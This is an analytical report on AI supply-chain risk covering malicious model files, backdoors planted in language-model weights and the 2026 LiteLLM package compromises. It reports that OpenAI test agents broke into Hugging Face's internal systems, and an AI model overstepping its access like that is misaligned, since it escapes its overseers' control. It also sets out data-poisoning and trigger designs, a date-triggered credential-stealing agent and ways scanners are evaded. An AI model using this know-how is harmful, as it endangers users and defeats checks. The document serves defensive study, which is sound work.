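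After an author deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else may also be able to register the same name, as Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025. A program that requests the model by author and title then gets whatever the new owner has uploaded. A program that requests one exact revision gets an error instead, because the new repository doesn't contain that revision. Unit 42 found such names in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

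### Who uses flagged models

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched for models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 and found 21,313 mentions of them in 5,040 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They also found 1,239 public demonstration apps that referred to the flagged models and 419 models fine-tuned from them.

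To see how programs use these models, the researchers kept 1,156 Python files and replaced every flagged model name with the same label. They then converted each program into a graph of its data and control flow and used an algorithm to find recurring patterns around the label. In one common pattern, the program passes the name to a loading function without any check, and some of those calls also enable `trust_remote_code`.

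Some projects may check a model's origin even though no such check appears in these patterns, because a search for frequent patterns can miss a precaution that only a few projects take. Such a search also cannot detect checks made outside the file, such as a company rule that engineers download only from an internal store of approved models. The result is good evidence of common practice in public code but much weaker evidence of what careful firms do.

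It is also unclear how many of the flagged models are dangerous. The most mentioned, with 976 mentions, is a dummy model that Hugging Face uses for testing. The second most mentioned is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, flagged because its pickle file can run code. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it have moved to safetensors. Someone would probably have noticed hostile code in a model downloaded so often, so this flag more likely marks a risky format than an attack.

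### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags any model that can run arbitrary code, regardless of intent, so these totals include risky files as well as hostile ones. They therefore don't show that the problem of malicious models has grown, although The Next Web (2026) cites them as evidence that it has.

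In an older count, JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded but called only ten of them "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Most of the rest appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but flagging them was not exactly a mistake, since they did run hidden code.

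Even a scanner that judged intent well would raise mostly false alarms, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a scanner checks N repositories, of which m are malicious. It catches a fraction s of the malicious ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others. The share of its alarms that are real is

sm / (sm + f(N − m)).

Düzgün's scan of 226,310 GGUF repositories found five malicious ones. If those were the only ones, a scanner that caught all five (s = 1) but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 226 false alarms. Only five of its 231 alarms, or about 2%, would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one clean repository in 45,000.

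| Clean repositories wrongly flagged | False alarms across the hub | Share of alarms that are real | Time between false alarms for a company that checks 40 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% | 25 years |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% | 250 years |
| 0.002% | 5 | 52% | 1,250 years |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Hugging Face would have to investigate hundreds of alarms to find five attacks, and its staff might well start to dismiss them. The insurer would rarely see an alarm and could reasonably reject every model that caused one. The calculation also depends on Düzgün having found every malicious repository. If there were 50 and the scanner caught them all, 18% of its alarms would be real at the same false-alarm rate.

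Measured false-alarm rates are hard to find. *Canary*, an anonymous project page, claims 24 malicious chat templates and no false positives in 185,000 GGUF models. If this is right, the true false-positive rate is probably below 3 in 185,000, or 0.0016%, by a standard statistical rule for events not yet observed. But whoever wrote the scanner's rules may also have decided which alarms were false, and may have adjusted the rules on the same models. Canary's count is nearly five times Düzgün's. The two projects may define "malicious" differently or have scanned at different times, or one of them may have missed many cases.

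The evidence that scanners miss malicious files is stronger. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that two models with malicious pickle code passed Hugging Face's checks. Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV found no problem, and the hub's own pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the models in Düzgün's scan. One model had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which hid it from any scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes of a file. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners look for. Attackers who have studied where a scanner looks and what it looks for will tend to evade it.

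Rebuilding the file avoids much of this difficulty, since nobody has to decide whether the original is malicious. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, can write a clean GGUF file with the same weights and without the hidden bytes. The insurer could do the same for every model it downloads, or accept only safetensors, and take the chat template from the original developer. It should also keep `trust_remote_code` off and keep passwords and keys off the machine that first opens the files. None of these steps would remove a backdoor in the weights, because a clean copy keeps the weights unchanged.

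These precautions also matter because the hub can be a target. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered any public model, dataset or demonstration app, but Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* notes that they could have reached the systems that manage the hub's source code. An insurer that had recorded its model's hash before July could check for itself whether the model had changed, rather than rely on Hugging Face's word.

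## Hidden behaviour in a model's weights

A model file that contains no code can still hold behaviour that someone planted in its weights. This behaviour, called a backdoor, appears only when a trigger is present, which is an input or condition the attacker chose. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model learned in training. For example, a certain phrase might make the insurer's assistant recommend paying any claim, and handlers who never encounter that phrase would find the assistant reliable.

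Other faults can look like backdoors. If the assistant writes curter replies to letters in poor English, it has probably picked up a bias from its training text. If a claimant can make it ignore its instructions by wording a letter cleverly, its safeguards are weak, and nobody had to tamper with it. If it misreads American dates, it has an accidental defect. These faults depend on the input, as a backdoor does, but with a backdoor someone chose the trigger, trained the model to respond to it and kept it secret.

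### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Some cases are hard to classify. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Without those details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or a 43% relative increase, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

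The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, five for each task. If the baseline also comes from 250, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details, so this single figure is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, the model repeatedly left severe security flaws in a website it built for a Uyghur group, but made milder mistakes on a site for a football fan club.

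DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. In some cases the model's written reasoning contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese content rules gave certain words negative associations, which affected unrelated work. If so, the insecure code is a side effect of that training, and the model has no backdoor in the strict sense.

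A programmer in Tibet gets code with the same security flaws whether the behaviour was planted or accidental. Intent matters more for finding the fault and getting it fixed. An attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to type and can send it whenever it is useful. Ordinary words tend to trigger an accidental fault, so a tester who uses the right vocabulary can find it, and an honest developer has a reason to fix it. But even the developer doesn't know which words are affected. The insurer should therefore test any model, whoever made it, with the names, places and subjects in its own letters.

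### What government tests of Chinese models measure

The US testing centre CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions, such as sending phishing emails in a simulation. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models.

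These numbers measure how weak the safeguards are, and neither is evidence of a backdoor. The jailbreak result matters little to an insurer whose staff do not want to misuse the assistant. The result on malicious instructions matters more, because a claimant's letter could contain them.

Later evaluations covered other properties. CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Anyone can see this conditional behaviour by asking the same question in two languages. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models in overall capability.

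The most recent is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August. It covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting a known flaw, it never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

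The evaluations are imperfect buying advice. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the capability scores describe products customers cannot buy. The ranking also depends on the test. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws in every run. That test included no Anthropic model and measured a narrower skill than the evaluations did.

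The US government's presentation was also openly political. When NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may still be right, but readers should judge them separately from the announcement.

ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* reports that some critics suspect Chinese models could serve as a backdoor for Chinese intelligence. It also quotes a security manager's estimate that such models cost 60% to 90% less to run. The published results described here don't measure hidden behaviour, so they neither support the suspicion nor rule it out. A backdoor's possible effects depend partly on the setting. The insurer's copy runs on servers the insurer rents, and the model cannot send letters to anyone unless the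 surrounding software gives it a way.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who hid a Trojan in a neural network in 2013. *BadNets* (2017) made it a research field. In that paper, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. They also found that the backdoor could survive retraining for another task.

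An attacker without access to the model can poison its training data by publishing web pages that a developer will later collect or by tampering with a dataset the developer buys. Attackers who can train models can also download a good one, add a backdoor with a little more training, and upload the altered checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) under a plausible name. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates such a backdoor in an open-weight agent that does its normal work but also sends out credentials when the system date is in 2026.

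The backdoor can also already be in the base model that the insurer fine-tunes. The insurer's adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains in them even after fine-tuning on clean claims. Fine-tuning may weaken its effect, but the insurer can't rely on that. In Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments, standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviour, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made it harder to detect. *You Are the Trigger* also cites 2026 work in which fine-tuning itself triggers the backdoor. An insurer that tested such a base model only before fine-tuning would miss the backdoor.

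### How much poisoned data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that larger models are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker controls, which implies that an attacker must supply more text to poison a model trained on a larger dataset. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more data, as is normal. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens.

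With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The result was similar when the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful questions only if they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

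Poisoning looks practical because one person could publish 250 web pages. But gibberish is harmless and easy to teach, and the team did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, or whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by current standards, and an attacker's pages would still have to get through any filtering the developer applies. The study shows that a large dataset is not enough to prevent poisoning, but it does not show that anyone can backdoor a leading model.

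Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

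The effect also appeared when the poison was visible. One model trained on 600 outdated bird names given to a user called Michael adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 modern bird names given to other users raised that share to 72%. In a test closer to real safety problems, the share of harmful answers under a particular system prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

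Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so training could link German to either of them. Linking it to the task takes a smaller adjustment, so that is what happens, and an ordinary question from Michael, which involves no list, gets an English answer. Clean examples show the same task without the hidden German influence. The task then no longer explains the difference, and the name does. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

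L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with P = 5,000, L is 3% when there is no clean data. It is 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and it stays at 3% if the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0). Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness to the measured 72% means little, but the model does predict the right shape. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect.

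These results seem to conflict with the finding that clean data hardly matters. A likely reason is that Souly and colleagues always included some contrast in their fine-tuning sets, by matching every harmful question that had the trigger with one that lacked it. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and poison they had made themselves, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

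The experiment still exposes a weakness in the Australian-led guide's advice to quarantine new data until it passes tests. Suppose the insurer buys old letters from an outside claims handler, all with that firm's letterhead. A model trained only on those letters might behave normally, and the letterhead might become a trigger only when the insurer adds its own letters. The insurer would also have to test the model trained on the final mixture.

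### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a fraction p of test prompts contains the trigger, and the insurer runs n independent tests. The chance that it never sees the planted behaviour is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, a set of 100 tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. About 3,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit. More generally, if the trigger appears in a small fraction p of prompts, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p tests.

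| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | about 3 trillion |

The last row is realistic for a deliberate trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so a million such prompts contain about 10⁹. The chance that they include the attacker's sequence is about 10⁹/10¹⁵, or one in a million. Customers are just as unlikely to type the sequence by accident, but this doesn't protect them from an attacker who types it on purpose.

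Triggers are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If one particular token works half the time wherever it appears, a random 1,000-token prompt activates the backdoor about once in 200 attempts, and 600 prompts are probably enough to find it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

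But other models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study responded much less to fragments, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. An attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses, so testers who rely on inexact triggers can miss backdoors made by careful attackers.

The formula also assumes that p is the same in testing and in use. For the agent in *SilentCall*, p was zero in any test with a 2025 date and became one on New Year's Day. Tests in December would not have revealed the behaviour, however many were run, unless someone had changed the date. Some triggers are spread over several messages in a conversation, so tests that send one message at a time would miss them.

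Finally, the formula holds only if a tester recognises the behaviour the first time it appears. One answer is enough to reveal an obvious insult, but not a tendency to write insecure code when certain words appear, because DeepSeek-R1 often wrote insecure code even when the prompt contained no sensitive words. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in insecure answers from 19% to 27.2% by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 410 answers to prompts with the suspected words and as many to prompts without them. The tester would also have to suspect the right words already.

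### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves mathematically that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In its example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor secretly keeps a key that makes it possible to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

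Their first proof applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The contractor adds a hidden check based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the model changes its answer. A bank that can only submit applications and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one. The proof assumes that attackers cannot forge the signatures. It does not cover a bank that inspects the inside of the model, where the check might be visible.

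The second proof covers that stronger bank, but only for two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The contractor uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even given the weights and training data. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, namely lattice problems for the random Fourier features model and a problem called planted clique for the neural network.

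Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of detection in general, since no detector can work for every model, but the backdoors attackers actually plant in language models may still be detectable. The known methods for planting backdoors that inspection can't detect are for models far simpler than the insurer's, and they require an attacker who controls the training process.

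*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Such an attacker teaches the model a secret rule through examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model cannot learn it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

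However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an insurer that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. Kaneko's proof is about working out the rule and doesn't settle whether anyone can detect that a backdoor exists. The proof would be most useful after an incident, when logs contain inputs that triggered the backdoor.

### What the detectors find

Microsoft's scanner starts without examples and relies on an observation by Bullwinkel and colleagues that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. The model outputs fragments of its training data, which often contain the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for phrases that the model processes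 almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that make its output more predictable and unlike its usual answers. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues or others had trained to repeat a fixed insult, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of clearing all 13. The scanner's last step used measures suited to repeated text and insecure code, so a search for other behaviour would need a new measure. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, and the paper lists variable triggers among its untested cases.

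The paper compares Microsoft's scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a planted output and checks whether the model always continues the same way. It caught 77% of the poisoned Llama models, against 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan caught 42% and had to be given the planted behaviour in advance. The scanner's developers ran this comparison, so the results may favour it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is useless against poisoning that makes a model write insecure code all the time.

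Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so Microsoft's approach could fail on it. Their method instead trains a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run 518 groups of test prompts through both models and rank the groups by how much the models differ.

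A perfect ranking would score 1. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the method scored 0.48 or 0.78, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed code word, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17. The researchers included a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This probably raised the scores. A person still has to read the ranked list and recognise what looks wrong.

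Other detectors look for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell when it is about to misbehave. Without knowing the trigger, they rank a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Researchers got this result on models they had backdoored themselves, and according to the paper, it may not carry over to another model family or to an attacker who trains a model to evade the classifier.

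False alarms are likely to remain a problem even for good detectors, because ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. An essay on LessWrong, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describes a model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This mechanically resembles a backdoor and is acceptable only because it is harmless. In practice, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action.

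The insurer can run a scan like Microsoft's on its open-weight model and should repeat it after fine-tuning. It cannot scan the hosted model because the scanner needs access to the model's files.

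## Compromised software packages and release systems

The source code of the insurer's gateway library is readable, unlike a model's weights, but the package on PyPI may differ from that code. In 2026 attackers twice used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a real gateway library, while its official source code stayed clean.

### How one stolen credential spreads

A package lists the other packages it needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. The installer picks the newest version in the range, then does the same for everything those packages need. If the insurer installs an agent framework that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, it gets the latest one on PyPI, even though nobody at the insurer chose LiteLLM. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies.

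PyPI accepts a new version from anyone who holds the project's publishing credential. A release pipeline often stores that credential next to keys for cloud accounts and source code. Malware that runs inside one project's pipeline can therefore steal the credentials it needs to publish malware in the next project.

Suppose each compromised package gives a thief publishing credentials for an average of k other packages, and a fraction q of those credentials still work when the thief tries them. Each compromised package then leads to kq more. If k is 4 and half the credentials work, the number of newly compromised packages doubles at each step, and one package leads to 32 new ones at the fifth step. If only a fifth work, each package leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the spread stops after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 packages, including the first. Real thieves choose their targets, so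 no average describes them well, but cancelling stolen credentials quickly lowers q and can matter as much as finding the malware.

### March 2026: a security scanner exposes LiteLLM's credentials

The first LiteLLM attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes the popular open-source vulnerability scanner Trivy. A criminal group called TeamPCP had stolen some of Aqua's credentials. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March, then replaced the credentials over several days. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua later explained that it had not cancelled all the old credentials at once. An attacker with one that still worked could have copied the new ones.

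On 19 March the group published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their pipelines. A tag is a label that the project can move to different code, so a pipeline that used the same tag as the day before could get the attackers' code. Only pipelines that specified the exact commit, a fixed state of the code identified by its hash, were safe from this.

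LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan the company's software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, identifies three causes of the compromise. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it installed the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that hold LiteLLM's Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). Trivy could therefore read these credentials, even though it did not need them to scan the software.

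The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. In 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, as ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that an audit of the source code on GitHub would have found nothing.

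Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, discovered the malware after a code editor plugin installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, according to the blog post *anatomy of a supply chain attack litellm on pypi* (2026). McMahon's computer then ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces this to a mistake by the attackers, which meant that each Python process the malware started ran the malware again. Better-written malware might have stayed up for much longer, so the 40 minutes are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would catch a careful attacker.

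LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of the official Docker image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. People who had pinned an earlier LiteLLM version were also safe, but anyone who built their own image during those 40 minutes without pinning LiteLLM could have received the malware.

The company advised affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it released a verified new version. Five weeks later LiteLLM announced that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a vulnerability in how the gateway checks API keys. An insurer that pinned 1.82.6 in March and then stopped reading notices was safe from the malware but still had the vulnerability.

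### How far the March theft reached

The stolen data surfaced in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of 433,909 files and linked 118,829 memory dumps and similar records from pipeline machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, used a dataset built from about 434,000 stolen files to estimate that nearly 2,500 organisations were exposed. It stressed that it had reconstructed exposure and had not counted confirmed breaches. The file counts are so close that both companies probably analysed the same stolen data, in which case their estimates don't independently confirm each other.

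The Russian magazine Xakep (2026) describes the 434,000 as pipelines, but the number of affected pipelines was probably far lower. LiteLLM had about 95 million downloads a month at the time, or roughly 88,000 in an average 40 minutes, and many of those would have been older versions. One infected machine could also send several files, especially since the second malicious version ran its malware every time Python started.

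The archive contains data linked to Nvidia, Volkswagen, Siemens and many other well-known companies. This is evidence that their secrets leaked, but not that anyone used them to break in. Even the link can be misleading, as with one file that carried an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from the systems of its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files name no company, so some organisations may never learn that their keys are in the archive.

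Security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that the data was genuine for several organisations, without naming them. One of the largest US technology companies told him that it had replaced all its stolen secrets long ago, but according to Xakep, he checked and found that nearly all of them still worked. LiteLLM is a confirmed victim of the earlier theft at Trivy, and its case shows what a thief can do with working credentials.

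### October 2026: the pipeline signs the malware

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It separated the pipeline's steps, pinned outside components and replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones that PyPI gives only to an approved pipeline. It signed its Docker images and moved releases to a private repository. The German magazine IT-Administrator (2026) reports that only an account that worked on one office laptop could publish. On 21 October, this improved pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

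The company first suspected that the attackers had found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Two days later it published a corrected account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), which traces the attack to a master key that had been public since May.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) sets out the steps in that account. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, exposing the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. The platform proposed code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token had all the owner's powers, although the platform needed only a few of them.

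On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to take the owner's token, then ran pipeline jobs that extracted similar tokens for two engineers. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company's reason, a "temporary push for more frequent releases". With the stolen tokens, the attacker could act as both engineers.

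To insert the malware, the attacker switched off the protection on a code branch and changed the release instructions. The pipeline then took its source from a lookalike repository whose owner's name differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen. The attacker used one stolen account to start the release, another to approve it, and a third to delete the pipeline's records. The release had a valid signature because the real pipeline had signed it.

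This sequence complicates the argument that monitoring gives useful warning. LiteLLM was warned in May, more than four months before the attacker used the key, but failed to act on part of the warning. In September, while the key still worked, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. Such audits cover a set period and usually test samples, so an audit can miss one key and still be useful. But a customer that relied on the report would not have known that the key was public.

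The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to about 13:20 UTC. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted it within six minutes, so most of the delay in removing it came after detection. This time the Docker images were also infected, and some stayed up until 14:20. The infected images included those with general labels such as "latest", which many users request instead of an exact version. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

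The security company Wiz put downloads of the compromised LiteLLM versions from PyPI at about 49,000. At its usual rate of 92 million downloads a month, the package would have had about 215,000 downloads in that time, so perhaps three-quarters were of older versions. The 49,000 figure is not a count of victims, because automated pipelines and security scanners also download packages.

About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). In a few cases, the attacker then listed the accounts and permissions in the victim's cloud. Removing the malicious package would not have stopped this, because the attacker already had the keys.

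### What each control would have stopped

LiteLLM's March reforms were a sensible response to that month's attack, and most would probably have prevented or limited it. But in October, the attacker had enough authority to use the new process as if they were the company.

| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins Trivy to an exact, verified version | Stops the theft of publishing credentials | No effect, since Trivy played no part |
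| Separate environments for scanning and publishing | Keep the publishing credentials away from the scanner | In place, but the attacker changed the publishing step itself |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Leave the thief little or no time to use them | In place, but the real pipeline obtained valid ones |
| Signed releases | Expose the direct upload, if users check signatures | In place for images, but the pipeline signed the malware |
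| Approval by two engineers | No effect, since the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Failed, since the attacker held both engineers' tokens |
| Approval from one office laptop | No effect, for the same reason | Probably blocks the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it |
| Prompt cancellation of exposed keys | At Aqua, probably prevents the attack on Trivy | Prevents the attack by this route |
| Review of the official source code | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
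| Users pin LiteLLM to an earlier version | Protects them | Protects them |

Requiring two people to approve a release protects it only if an attacker cannot easily get both people's credentials. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each engineer's token and the two thefts are independent, the thief gets both in an average of one in 10,000 attempts. In October the thefts were not independent, because the owner's token gave access to pipeline jobs that exposed the other two tokens. Credentials that require each approver to touch a physical device would have been harder to steal this way.

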